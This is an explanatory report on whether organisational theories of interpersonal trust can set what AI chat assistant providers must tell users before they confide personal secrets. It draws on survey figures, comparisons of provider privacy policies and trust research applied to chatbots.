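# Can theories of trust between people specify what an AI assistant must disclose before users confess to it?

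## What people confess to chat assistants and who can read it

A chat assistant is a program that answers typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each uses a large language model, a system that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce a fitting reply. The model runs on computers the company controls, so the company receives whatever users tell the assistant. People send these assistants homework and spreadsheets, but also tell them about their debts, affairs, symptoms and things they have done wrong.

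In one account from organisational psychology, people trust someone enough to take a risk when they find skill, goodwill and principle in that person. The account was developed to explain trust among managers, employees and colleagues. A newer question is whether it can also settle what an assistant, or the company behind it, must tell users before they confide in the assistant. That question is awkward because it is not obvious who the user is trusting.

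"Disclosure" has three meanings that matter here, so this report uses a separate term for each. Psychologists use the word for what people reveal about themselves. This report uses "confession" for something a user tells an assistant that could harm the user if it reached certain other people. A confession need not involve guilt. It could be a pregnancy that an employer does not know about, or a plan to leave a violent partner. Lawyers and regulators use "disclosure" for what a company has to tell its customers. This report uses "notice" for what an assistant or its provider (the company that runs the assistant and holds the conversations) tells the user about itself and about what happens to a confession. In privacy policies, "disclosing" means giving a user's data to somebody else, which this report calls "release".

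### How many people confide

By June 2026, 49% of American adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Far fewer use them for personal matters. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) puts the share at 27% of adults who use the internet, based on a YouGov survey conducted from 18 to 22 May 2026. The detailed results in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) come from 1,000 of these personal users, with a margin of error of 3.68 points. YouGov interviewed 4,000 adults to find them, according to Kim Da-un's *사람보다 네가 더 좋아* ("I like you better than people"), published by the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). Among adults under 50, the share is almost 40%, more than twice the share among older adults, according to *Elon research on Americans’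 use of AI companions*.

None of these figures counts confessions. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's questionnaire lists seven uses. Some are close to confiding, such as discussing feelings or asking for relationship advice, while others are amusement, role play and romantic chat. The 27% can therefore include both a person who asks Gemini for jokes and one who admits to an affair.

In *The AI Privacy Problem* (2026), a survey of nearly 2,000 American adults, DuckDuckGo asked more directly about confessions to chatbots. Of the AI users, 32% said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a parent or close friend, a colleague, or a doctor or therapist. The figure was 56% among self-described AI enthusiasts, 43% among users with children at home and 25% among users without. DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and runs a rival chat service, Duck.ai, so it gains when people worry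 about other companies' assistants.

The question is worded so broadly that a user who has told her sister, but not her doctor, about a lump appears to count among the 32%. DuckDuckGo also describes the parents' figure in one place as things they "never shared with another person", which is a much stronger claim than the list of confidants supports. The 32% is a share of AI users, not of all adults, so if about half of adults use chatbots, it comes to roughly one adult in six. That is still a great many people. DuckDuckGo's commercial motive does not make the number wrong, but it is a reason to treat the number as an upper estimate until someone without a product to sell repeats the question.

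The habit may be more common elsewhere. Kim reports that the South Korean recruitment service Catch surveyed 1,110 young job seekers in August 2026, and 70% had confided worries or inner feelings to generative AI. Asked where they turn first with a worry, 31% named a friend, 26% AI, 18% family and 4% a professional counsellor. The survey covered job seekers on a recruitment site, not young Koreans in general, and a worry about interviews is at most a mild confession. The only evidence of the secrets themselves comes from collections. The News International's *Americans are revealing their AI secrets* (2026) describes one, about 400 anonymous notecards that Olivia Tai has gathered from strangers for a project named What We Tell AI.

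Confiding in chatbots has spread even though more American adults think chatbots hurt people who use them for social and mental health support than think they help. *Do Americans think chatbots hurt or help people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026) reports this finding from a Pew survey of 3,488 adults conducted between 22 and 28 June 2026. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young adults are the age group most likely to expect AI to be bad for them personally. Experiments are needed to explain why people confide anyway, but ignorance may play some part. In the DuckDuckGo survey, 53% did not know or were not sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that law enforcement can subpoena a chat.

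### The path of one message

Suppose a nurse tells an assistant that she has been taking sedatives from her ward's cupboard. Her employer, her licensing board and the police would all find that message useful. Who may read it depends largely on terms the assistant's provider has already written.

The main document for ChatGPT is the 10 September version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). For Gemini it is Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), dated 29 June, and a set of questions and answers that Google revised on 15 July. Anthropic's policy for Claude took effect on 8 July 2026, and ConductAtlas, a website that records changes in company terms, compares its wording with the January version. Anthropic lists its storage periods on a separate page, *How long do you store my data?* All of these documents cover consumer accounts, while business customers have their own agreements.

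The message first goes into storage, where the periods differ a good deal.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | until the user deletes it | until the user deletes it, or as long as "reasonably necessary" | 18 months, unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| Erasure after the user deletes | within 30 days | within 30 days | no period in the Gemini notice |
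| Temporary or "Incognito" chat | up to 30 days | no separate period | 72 hours |
| Copy for training or human review | no fixed limit once it no longer identifies the user | up to 5 years, without identifying details | up to 3 years for chats a reviewer has read |
| Chat that breaks the provider's rules | no fixed limit | up to 2 years, and up to 7 for the safety score | no fixed limit |

Deleting a chat removes the copy that the nurse can see but may not remove other copies. Google separates a chat from the user's account before passing it to outside reviewers, so deleting the chat later does not remove the reviewed copy. OpenAI makes a similar exception for chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account for training.

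Assistants also carry information from one chat into the next, a feature that providers call memory, which could expose a confession to someone at home. If the nurse's husband borrows her laptop and asks about trouble sleeping, an assistant with memory switched on could draw on what she told it. Google warns that Gemini may use sensitive information from past chats to personalise its answers, and advises users to open a temporary chat for anything they do not want it to remember. Users have to delete an old chat to stop Gemini from drawing on it. OpenAI lists deleting a conversation and deleting a "Memory" as separate steps, and a user in a hurry could easily miss one of them.

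Providers also use conversations to train later models. OpenAI and Anthropic may do so unless the user opts out, and Google does so while a setting named Keep Activity is on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reports that Anthropic previously trained on chats only if users had turned the setting on. Anthropic (2025) gave an equally accurate but different impression of the change, presenting it as a decision for each user, who had to make a selection by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude.

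Opting out of training also has exceptions. Under the July policy that ConductAtlas reproduces, Anthropic still uses a conversation for model improvement if its systems flag it for safety review or the user reports it. The company's storage page omits them and says that once a user turns the setting off, "we will not use your previous or new chats or coding sessions" for future training. A nurse who read only that page would not learn of the exceptions, and a safety filter might flag a conversation about stolen sedatives. At Google, if a user with Keep Activity off rates a reply, the company collects the rating and up to 24 hours of the preceding chat, and may keep both for three years.

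The three differ more on advertising. OpenAI may use personal data, including chats, to personalise the advertisements it shows to users of its Free and Go plans, depending on their settings. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and would tell users if that changed. Claude has no advertisements, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

Providers also monitor chats for misuse, mostly with automated systems. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content on its services to prevent fraud, illegal activity and abuse. Anthropic runs automated systems that score chats against its usage rules, and it can keep the scores five years longer than the chats. People read some conversations as well. Google is the most open about this. Its reviewers, some of them employed by contractors, read a portion of chats to judge the quality of replies and to look for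 violations. Switching off Keep Activity stops the quality review but not the review for violations. Google tells users, "Please don't enter confidential information that you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Even with the account name removed, a message that mentions the hospital, the ward and the night shift can identify its writer. OpenAI's policy lists vendors of "support and safety services" among those who may handle personal data, but gives no comparable description of who reads what.

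Some possible readers are much closer to the nurse than a contractor is. If she had used a ChatGPT account provided by the hospital, the hospital's administrators could have opened her conversations. Anthropic may link an account to an employer's if the user signed up with a work email address. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's receive an alert when OpenAI detects a serious safety concern.

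The terms have drawn the most criticism for how they handle release to the authorities. All three providers comply with legal demands, and two also claim considerable discretion to share data. OpenAI may share data with governments, "industry peers" or other third parties to prevent illegal activity, to protect the public, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has broken the law or its terms. Anthropic may release data if it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary for purposes such as obeying the law, preventing serious harm to people or property, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and enforcing its terms.

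*Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the clause replaces a warrant requirement with good faith, but the earlier policy did not require a warrant. The January text, preserved by ConductAtlas, already allowed Anthropic to give personal data to government authorities "in response to their requests for such information or to assist in investigations", and to third parties where Anthropic judged this necessary for someone's health or safety. The July text does add an express power to act against illegal activity of any kind, where the January text named fraud and credit risk. The new power would cover the case of the nurse's sedatives.

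These discretionary clauses allow OpenAI and Anthropic to report her but neither require them to nor commit them not to, so she could read every line and still be unable to predict what would happen. How often providers do go to the police and whether a court would treat such a chat as privileged are separate questions. Google's Gemini notice is narrower on this point, mentioning legal process and enforceable government requests, but it only supplements the company's general privacy policy.

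Formal demands for user data follow a more settled procedure. Under its December 2025 law enforcement policy, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days if an American agency makes a valid request, and for another 90 if the agency asks again (OpenAI, 2025). Its Irish subsidiary requires an order authorised by a judge before it releases anything to the Irish authorities.

Private lawsuits can reach more chats than police requests do. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge hearing the *New York Times* copyright case against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve chats it would otherwise have erased, including those that users had deleted. In January 2026 District Judge Sidney Stein upheld a separate order that OpenAI hand over 20 million de-identified conversations. *Delete Doesn't Mean Deleted. Just Ask OpenAI*, a newsletter essay, describes both rulings. OpenAI appealed the preservation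 order, which did not cover Enterprise customers or business customers whose chats OpenAI never stored. The users it did cover were not parties to the lawsuit and could not opt out through their account settings.

Last, the provider may change owners. In a sale, reorganisation or bankruptcy, OpenAI may show personal data to the other side while the parties examine the deal, and then transfer it "along with other assets". Anthropic's policy has a similar clause for mergers and bankruptcy. Neither clause contains a promise that the buyer will keep to the old terms. The Gemini notice has no such clause.

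### The question and three answers to it

The nurse could find nearly all of this in writing before typing anything. But it fills many pages across several documents and is qualified by exceptions, and few people would read it at the end of a night shift. Someone has to decide which parts a provider must show her, and on what principle. Can the psychologists' account of trust between people supply that principle?

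One answer is that theories of trust between people can specify what to disclose, because users judge an assistant much as they judge a person. On this view, the notice users see before they confess should tell them what the assistant can do, whose interests it serves and which principles it follows. A second answer is that an assistant is the wrong thing to trust, and that the notice should describe the company, which holds the conversations and decides who sees them. A third answer is to base the notice on confidentiality rules instead of trust. These would be like the rules that bind doctors, lawyers and therapists, which specify who may learn of a confession and when.

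## How organisational psychology explains trust in a person

Anyone using trust theory to decide what the nurse should learn before she types will probably start with the model in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which sets out to explain why one person at work trusts another. It is known as the ABI model, after ability, benevolence and integrity, the qualities people look for in someone they may have to depend on.

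Organisational psychology's account of trust in a person began as a response to a business problem. American companies were giving work to self-directed teams, whose members no supervisor could watch all day, and employees with increasingly varied backgrounds could not rely on being alike. Contracts and controls partly made up for missing trust, though earlier writers had called such legal remedies weak and impersonal substitutes for it. Mayer and colleagues thought research on trust had suffered because it confused the reasons for trusting, trust itself and what people do once they trust. They also wanted any claim about trust to name a trustor, who does the trusting, and a trustee, who is trusted.

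### Trust is a willingness

"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose.

Suppose the nurse considers telling her ward manager, rather than an assistant, about the sedatives. She could be willing to do so for years, and trust the manager all that time, without taking any risk. The risk begins when she tells the manager. Mayer and colleagues call this step "risk taking in relationship", and it requires a particular other person. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but he does not trust the weather, because the weather is not a party he could make himself vulnerable to. A confession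 is risk taking in relationship, and it can result from trust or from other things.

"An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust" distinguishes trust from cooperation and confidence. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming her. She appears to trust the colleague, but she cooperates because she sees little risk. The paper takes the distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. People who leave home each morning without a weapon, and never consider taking one, are confident. They trust only if they have recognised that others might let them down and go ahead anyway. By that standard, a user who has never wondered who can read her chats does not yet trust anybody with them.

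Of the concepts close to trust, predictability matters most for a disclosure notice. It differs from trust, although both reduce uncertainty and several earlier definitions more or less equated them. If a boss always "shoots the messenger", his staff can predict how he will react to bad news, so they keep it from him. A colleague who reliably puts himself first when there is something to share out is also predictable, but that gives others no reason to trust him. People can also be predictable because of something outside them, such as a strict system of control, and a trustor might be unwilling to depend on them without it. Mayer and colleagues suggest that strong controls can even hold back trust, because colleagues attribute good behaviour to the controls and learn little about the person.

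A notice that told the nurse exactly who would read her message would make the outcome more predictable. On this account, it might not make her trust anyone, and if the readers included her licensing board, it would probably reduce her trust. The notice can still serve her well, so the amount of trust it produces is a poor test of its quality.

### What the trustor sees in the trustee

Mayer and colleagues call a person's general readiness to trust others the propensity to trust. They treat it as a stable trait that varies with upbringing, personality and culture. They propose (Proposition 1) that the higher a person's propensity, the more she will trust someone she has no information about.

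A person's general propensity to trust cannot explain why they trust one colleague and not another. To explain this difference, the paper reviews more than twenty earlier lists of grounds for trust, ranging from one item to ten, and reduces them to three grounds.

Ability is the set of skills that gives someone influence in a particular field. Ability in one field does not automatically carry over to another. A firm may rely on a gifted analyst for its figures but not want him to make the first call to an important customer.

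Benevolence is the extent to which the trustor believes that the trustee wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. An example is a mentor who helps a younger colleague without being required or paid to. Such goodwill involves some attachment to this particular trustor, so it is not quite the same as general kindness.

Integrity, in their sense, means that the trustee keeps to a set of principles that the trustor finds acceptable. Someone who consistently pursues profit at any cost therefore lacks integrity in the eyes of a trustor who rejects that principle. People judge integrity from the trustee's past conduct, what others report, the trustee's sense of justice, and whether the trustee's words match their deeds. A footnote in the paper notes that Aristotle's *Rhetoric* had already based a speaker's credibility on intelligence, character and goodwill, which is close to the paper's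 own list of ability, integrity and benevolence.

Proposition 2 brings the pieces together: trust depends on the trustee's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity and on the trustor's propensity. In symbols,

T = f(A, B, I, P)

where T is trust, A, B and I are the three perceptions and P is propensity. The paper leaves the function f open. It assigns no weights, and the authors ask, without answering, how low one factor can fall before trust fails. They do say that each factor runs along a scale and can vary separately from the others, and that a serious lack of any one can undermine trust. Propensity may also change how much the other three count. If a manager has been generous to one employee while treating others badly, a trusting employee may rely on the generosity, and a wary one may wonder when her own turn will come.

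According to Proposition 3, integrity matters most to trust early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about a manager's integrity from other people and by watching from a distance, but has little evidence yet of how the manager feels about her. According to Proposition 4, benevolence matters more as the relationship develops.

All of these inputs are perceptions. The formula does not include how trustworthy the trustee actually is. The paper says explicitly that, for integrity, what counts is the level the trustor perceives, whatever the reasons for that perception. A manager who fakes concern well enough therefore gets the same trust as one who feels it. This is reasonable in a theory meant to predict when people trust, since people can act only on what they believe. But it does not establish what a trustee has a duty to tell them. The finding that perceived benevolence raises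 trust shows what would persuade the nurse, and a dishonest trustee could use it as easily as an honest one. The paper comes closest to addressing when people should trust in its remark on "blind trust", which describes people who repeatedly trust in situations that most others would agree do not warrant it.

### From willingness to risk

According to Proposition 5, risk taking depends on trust and on the perceived risk of the act. The underlying rule is that the trustor takes the risk if her trust exceeds the risk she perceives, and holds back if it falls short. She therefore confesses when T > R, where T is her trust and R is the perceived risk.

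"Perceived risk" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It covers the trustor's beliefs about likely gains and losses apart from her relationship with this particular trustee. The nurse's belief about whether her ward manager would report her is a matter of trust. Perceived risk includes her beliefs about how losing her licence would affect her, the next stock check of the cupboard, possible gains such as help with stopping, the balance of power between her and the manager, and the other people she could turn to. She might therefore tell the manager about a missed appointment but not about the sedatives, even though she trusts the manager just as much in both cases.

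Mayer and colleagues give no common unit for trust and risk, so nobody can use their rule to predict whether a given employee will speak. The rule does show the direction of a change, since more trust or a smaller perceived risk makes a confession more likely. An onlooker who sees only the confession cannot tell which of the two caused it. For example, most respondents to the DuckDuckGo survey did not know about subpoenas, and someone unaware of a danger can confess with very little trust. For much the same reason, Mayer and colleagues ask researchers to measure willingness and risk taking separately, using surveys for the first and observed behaviour for the second.

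Under Proposition 6, the outcome of taking a risk leads the trustor to revise her perceptions of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, which then shape how much she trusts him the next time. A manager who gives an employee a task on which her own standing depends will think better of him if he does it well and worse of him if he botches it. Whether she attributes a failure to incompetence or to a lack of care depends on the circumstances.

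This loop is the only part of the model where actual trustworthiness can correct a false impression, and it works badly with secrets because a leak is often harder to see than a botched task. If the ward manager quietly passed the nurse's story to the personnel department and nothing followed for a year, the nurse would count the conversation as a success and trust her manager more. There is also less evidence for the loop than for the rest of the model. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust*, found that most research took a static "snapshot" of trust and seldom measured it over time. Such studies cannot show whether outcomes change perceptions, or whether benevolence comes to matter more as people get to know each other.

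### Telling the manager about a mistake

The 1995 paper gives a small example of confession, in which an employee is assessing a possible mentor. The mentor is a manager who knows the profession and the company and understands its politics. These qualities show that he could be useful, but not that he would be. He also has a record of treating other people honourably, so he scores highly on integrity too. Would the employee now "divulge sensitive information about mistakes or shortcomings" to him?

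Perhaps not, they answer, because the manager may have no particular attachment to her. A benevolent manager might try to protect her from the consequences of the mistake, but a less benevolent one might use what he has learned however best helps the company, even at her expense.

The case depends on benevolence because a confession creates a conflict of interest that an ordinary task does not. When an employee asks a skilled and principled manager to check a budget, both want the budget to be right. Once she tells him that she lost the company a client, her interests and the company's may diverge, and she cannot tell from his skill and principles whose side he will take. His integrity could even lead him to act against her. In the nurse's case, a conscientious ward manager may believe that she must report missing drugs. The nurse may accept that principle and respect the manager for holding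 it, but keep quiet because she expects the manager to act on it.

Goodwill alone is not enough either, because handling another person's secret takes skill, including knowing who must not find out. Mayer and colleagues point out that a kind manager who lacks ability may not know who in the organisation should hear about what, and could seriously damage the employee's career while trying to help.

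Another difficulty is that the employee may not yet know the manager well enough to judge his benevolence, and may have to make herself vulnerable to find out. The paper compares this first step to blind faith. In practice, a careful employee might first admit a small mistake, see whether she hears about it again, and tell him about something larger months later. This requires repeated dealings with the same person and works only if she would hear about a betrayal.

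### Keeping a secret and feeling close

The ABI model includes a case of confession, but it was not designed around secrets. Three other lines of work address secrets more directly.

Butler (1991), in *Toward Understanding and Measuring Conditions of Trust*, asked what managers look for. From 84 interviews with managers and two earlier studies, he drew ten conditions of trust, including discreetness. He developed questionnaire scales for the conditions with 1,531 management students, then checked the scales on further groups of students, on 180 managers and 173 of their subordinates, and on 111 machine operators. Mayer and colleagues argue that their three factors cover all ten conditions.

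| Factor in the ABI model | Butler's conditions |
|---|---|
| Ability | Competence |
| Benevolence | Availability, loyalty, openness, receptivity |
| Integrity | Consistency, discreetness, fairness, integrity, promise fulfilment |

The shorter list is easier to test, but it reduces discreetness to one of five parts of integrity. A manager can be fair, consistent and true to her word and still repeat what she hears in confidence, and the usual questionnaire hardly measures this. *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (Colquitt, Scott and LePine, 2007) lists the items that Mayer and Davis published in 1999 to measure the three factors. The six on integrity concern justice, fairness, consistency, values, principles and sticking to one's word, and none concerns keeping a confidence. The closest item, on the benevolence scale, is that the trustee "would not knowingly do anything to hurt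 me".

Discretion does not clearly belong under integrity, either. In Mayer and colleagues' example of the employee's mistake, the manager protects her out of attachment to her, which is benevolence. Some people keep everyone's secrets on principle, while others keep only the secrets of people they like. If the nurse expected to fall out with her manager, she would be safer with one who kept secrets on principle, unless that principle made an exception for stolen drugs.

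McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, distinguished two kinds of trust. Cognition-based trust comes from judging someone to be reliable and dependable. Affect-based trust comes from an emotional bond in which each person cares about the other. To test this distinction, he recruited students and alumni of an executive business course in southern California. Each named two colleagues, one from those they worked with best and one from those they worked with less well. This gave him 194 managers and professionals, whom he arranged into 175 pairs.

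The two kinds of trust had a correlation of 0.63 (0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one), but a model that treated them as separate fitted the data better than one that combined them. They also had different sources. Managers felt more affect-based trust in colleagues they dealt with often, and in colleagues who reported taking a personal interest in them and listening to their problems. Practical help with heavy workloads made no detectable difference once the model included the other factors.

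Cognition-based trust was unrelated to how reliably the colleague did the job, which is odd because this kind of trust is supposed to rest on reliability. It might mean that people judge reliability badly. But the colleagues rated their own reliability, and nearly all of them rated it very high, so there was little variation for trust to correlate with. I perhaps find this second explanation more likely than the theory's critics do.

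McAllister also argued that affect-based trust can outlast the judgement it grew from. Once a person is convinced that a colleague cares about her, she tends to explain away evidence against it. If he is right, the feedback loop in the ABI model is weakest between people who feel close, who are also the most likely to confide in each other.

Three of the five items in McAllister's measure of affect-based trust ask about sharing feelings, talking freely about difficulties or sharing problems, so a researcher who uses it to predict confiding is partly using confiding to predict confiding. According to a summary of his study on the Psych Safety website, a 2023 review by Legood and colleagues concluded that his definitions and scales do not separate the emotional basis of trust from the cognitive one well enough, and that researchers should stop using them for affect-based trust.

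The division between cognition-based and affect-based trust still plausibly matches the ABI factors. *Revisiting the trustworthiness–trust relationship* proposes that cognition-based trust comes mainly from ability and integrity of conduct, and affect-based trust mainly from benevolence and shared values. Data from two samples largely supported this.

Gillespie's Behavioral Trust Inventory (2003) instead divides the willingness to be vulnerable into two parts. Half of the questionnaire measures reliance, the willingness to depend on someone's skill and judgement, for example by delegating a task to them. The other half measures disclosure, which Gillespie uses in the psychologists' sense to mean the willingness to share sensitive information about work or oneself, including admitting mistakes. The nurse might gladly let her ward manager plan her shifts but never tell the manager about the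 sedatives, and a single trust score would hide that difference.

*Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* (Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments based on Gillespie's distinction. In two of them participants read about a fictional colleague, and in the third they described a real one. The researchers varied whether the colleague was dependable and whether there was a bond of care, then asked how willing participants were to rely on the colleague and to share sensitive information. Dependability could mostly make up for a missing bond when participants had to rely on the colleague, but not when they had to confide.

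These are intentions, and Mayer and colleagues would want to see behaviour. The participants in the first experiment were 229 Canadian undergraduates, with an average age of about 20, who risked nothing by imagining a confession. But Gill and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by van der Werff and Buckley that followed trust over time and found that benevolence was the only ABI factor that consistently predicted disclosure. Together with the case of the employee's mistake, this reasonably suggests that people confide where they feel cared for. That weakens the hope that a notice could influence confessions, because facts about competence and rules mostly build the other kind of trust.

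### The 2007 meta-analysis

In the broadest test of the model, Colquitt and colleagues combined results from 119 of the 249 articles they found on trust, covering 132 separate samples of adults in task-focused settings. They corrected each correlation for the unreliability of the questionnaires, which makes the figures somewhat larger. They also estimated how much each factor contributes to trust when the other three stay constant.

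| | Correlation with trust | Contribution with the others constant | Samples | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.67 | 0.39 | 18 | 3,885 |
| Benevolence | 0.63 | 0.26 | 20 | 3,326 |
| Integrity | 0.62 | 0.15 | 35 | 7,284 |
| Propensity to trust | 0.27 | 0.12 | 10 | 1,514 |

A contribution of 0.39 means that when two trustors differ by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in how able they find the trustee, their trust differs by 0.39 of a standard deviation. All four contributions were statistically significant, so Proposition 2 is well supported. However, the three perceptions are strongly correlated (0.62 to 0.68), since people who think a colleague is capable also tend to think he is kind and honest. This makes the separate contributions less certain than they appear in the table.

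Ability ranks first in these studies, while benevolence ranks first in research on confiding. The findings need not conflict, because most of the studies here measured general trust between people who worked together, which depends heavily on skill. Colquitt and colleagues suspected that the order varies from job to job, but they had too few studies to establish this. Anyone who used the overall ranking to decide what people need to know before confessing would tell them too much about competence.

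Integrity correlated with trust at 0.67 when the trustee was a leader but only 0.13 when the trustee was a co-worker, although the co-worker figure comes from four samples. Colquitt and colleagues suggest that fairness and kept promises matter more when the other person has power. Someone who confesses to a boss is dealing with such a person, and the confession gives the boss a little more power.

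The correlation between trust and risk taking was weaker, at 0.42, across 13 samples and 1,384 people. Trust was therefore associated with about 18% of the variation in risk taking (0.42 squared). If the threshold rule is right, perceived risk should account for some of the rest. The researchers counted several acts as risk taking, including delegating an important task, choosing not to monitor someone and sharing information openly. Only the last resembles a confession, and the meta-analysis gives no separate figure for it. Results also differed considerably between studies, and sampling error and other technical causes explained only a quarter of that variation.

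The meta-analysis data departed from the 1995 model in one respect. Ability and integrity still predicted risk taking after the researchers controlled for trust, whereas the model says the three perceptions influence behaviour only through trust. People sometimes take risks on a capable or principled colleague that their stated trust does not explain.

This evidence doesn't establish cause and effect. Many of the studies asked the same people about everything at one time, which can inflate correlations. With this design, it is also possible that people confided in someone first and then came to think well of him.

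### Where the model stops

Mayer and colleagues limited their theory to trust between one specific trustor and one specific trustee, excluding trust within a whole social system. The theory covers trust in one direction, so it does not explain how two people come to trust each other. McAllister's emotional bond, by contrast, is mutual by definition. Mayer and colleagues developed their theory for relationships in organisations and warned that its propositions may not hold elsewhere. They set aside research on dating couples because trust between partners may have a different basis. Much of what people confess, including affairs and family quarrels, concerns the kind of relationship they left out.

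They also insisted that a question about whether you trust someone must specify what you trust them to do. The nurse may trust her ward manager to know about withdrawal symptoms but not to keep a secret, and she can learn little about either from evidence about the other.

The definition's most consequential condition is that the trustee must be an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives "to act and react with volition" towards her. A colleague easily meets this condition. The same three authors extended the model to whole organisations in 2007, and other researchers have since tested it on chatbots. The definition can cover both because the trustor need only perceive a will in the other party. But she must also know which party she is dealing with. The nurse knows exactly whom she is talking to in her manager's office, but she may be much less sure when she types to an AI assistant.

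## The view that the same model can set an assistant's disclosures

The nurse may be unsure what she is typing to, but she will probably treat it much as she would a person. The case for applying the ABI model to assistants starts from that habit. If users judge an assistant by its apparent skill, goodwill and principles, they need to know the same things about it as about a human confidant, and the model already sorts those things under three headings. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of thirty years of work, describes the 1995 model as a prominent theoretical basis for studying trust in automation and AI.

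*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people treat AI systems as social agents. People apply social rules to machines and perceive personalities in them. In virtual reality, they shift their moral judgements towards those of AI avatars, as they do towards those of a group of humans. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". Some philosophers hold that nobody can, strictly speaking, trust an AI, but Everett and colleagues treat that as a separate question from how people behave.

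People who confide in machines behave similarly. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites comparisons in which people chose much the same topics when opening up to a human, a humanoid robot or a voice-only agent. The interviewees in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), who used general chatbots for their mental health, tended to feel comfortable telling the chatbots what they would tell a therapist, and often did not think to leave out identifying details. A participant in the diary study *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* trusted the chatbot Woebot itself to be discreet, saying "It will not speak out about what I said".

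Some evidence points the other way. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent replication with familiar desktop computers that found narrower signs of social responses than the original research, and suggested that novelty may influence when they occur. If so, the habit could weaken as assistants become ordinary. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists* notes an older proposal that people facing a machine weigh rewards, such as practical advice, against drawbacks, such as embarrassment. The ABI model can accommodate some of this because it has a term for perceived risk.

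### Conversea

Lalot and Bertram (2024) ran the most direct test of the model on a chatbot. In *When the bot walks the talk*, they examined whether trust in a chatbot has the same causes and consequences as trust in a person. They ran two pilot studies with 313 participants in total and a main study with 1,001.

*Conversing with chatbots* (Kern, 2025), an article published by the university, describes the procedure. Participants saw example conversations between users and Conversea, a text chatbot the researchers had invented, and then imagined talking to it themselves. The researchers compared an impersonal chatbot with one that had personalised features, such as addressing users by name and referring to previous conversations.

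The measures follow the 1995 model closely. Participants rated Conversea's ability, integrity and benevolence, their trust in it, and their general propensity to trust smart technology. Lalot and Bertram also measured anthropomorphism, how far participants saw human characteristics in the chatbot. To measure the consequences of trust, they asked about participants' intentions to use Conversea and their willingness to disclose personal information to it.

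Lalot and Bertram concluded that the model suits chatbots. Participants who saw Conversea as more trustworthy trusted it more, and its perceived ability and integrity accounted for this link. Anthropomorphism and the propensity to trust smart technology also predicted trust. Participants who trusted the chatbot more were more willing to use it and to tell it personal things. This last result matters most here because it connects the three perceptions to something like a confession. However, Lalot and Bertram measured trust rather than manipulating it, so part of the link between trust and disclosure may come from people who are open with everyone.

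Lalot told Kern that participants credited these qualities to the AI directly, "not just to the company behind it". This helps the case for applying the model to an assistant's disclosures, because if users are judging the assistant, a notice that describes it is relevant to that judgement.

The results on personalisation fit this view less well. Participants found the personalised Conversea more able, more benevolent and more human than the impersonal one, and they were more willing to use it. They did not find it significantly higher in integrity, and they did not trust it more. Anthropomorphism, not trust, explained why they were more willing to use it. The paper's abstract reports this effect only for use, but Lalot told Kern that personalisation also made people more willing to share personal information. If it did, a chatbot can get more confessions by using someone's name, without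 earning any more trust. The ABI model does not include this effect. Colquitt and colleagues also found risk taking between people that trust did not explain, but it depended on the other person's skill and principles, which are much better reasons to take a risk than a chatbot's use of a name and its memory.

### Tests since Conversea

Mao and colleagues tested whether users form three separate judgements about an assistant. In July 2026 they had 270 American Reddit users install a browser extension that showed an "AI Assistant" panel beside a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines. They randomly assigned each participant a panel with either one function or three, and with or without a short box explaining why the assistant had produced its output. Afterwards participants rated the assistant's ability, integrity and benevolence, and how intelligent and humanlike it seemed.

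The three judgements were related but distinct. Ability and integrity overlapped most, at 0.68 on a measure where a value near 1 would mean that both sets of questions captured the same thing. Colquitt and colleagues found overlaps of about that size for human trustees.

| | Average rating (1 to 7) | Link with seeming intelligent | Link with seeming human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 5.40 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
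| Integrity | 4.81 | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Benevolence | 4.14 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

The links for seeming clever are calculated with seeming human held constant, and vice versa. Seeming clever is linked to higher ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity. Seeming human is linked only to higher benevolence, as its links with ability and integrity are too small to distinguish from zero. Participants gave all these ratings in a single survey, so the table cannot show which perception came first. The pattern does fit the Basel result, in which a friendlier manner raised perceived benevolence but did not change perceived integrity.

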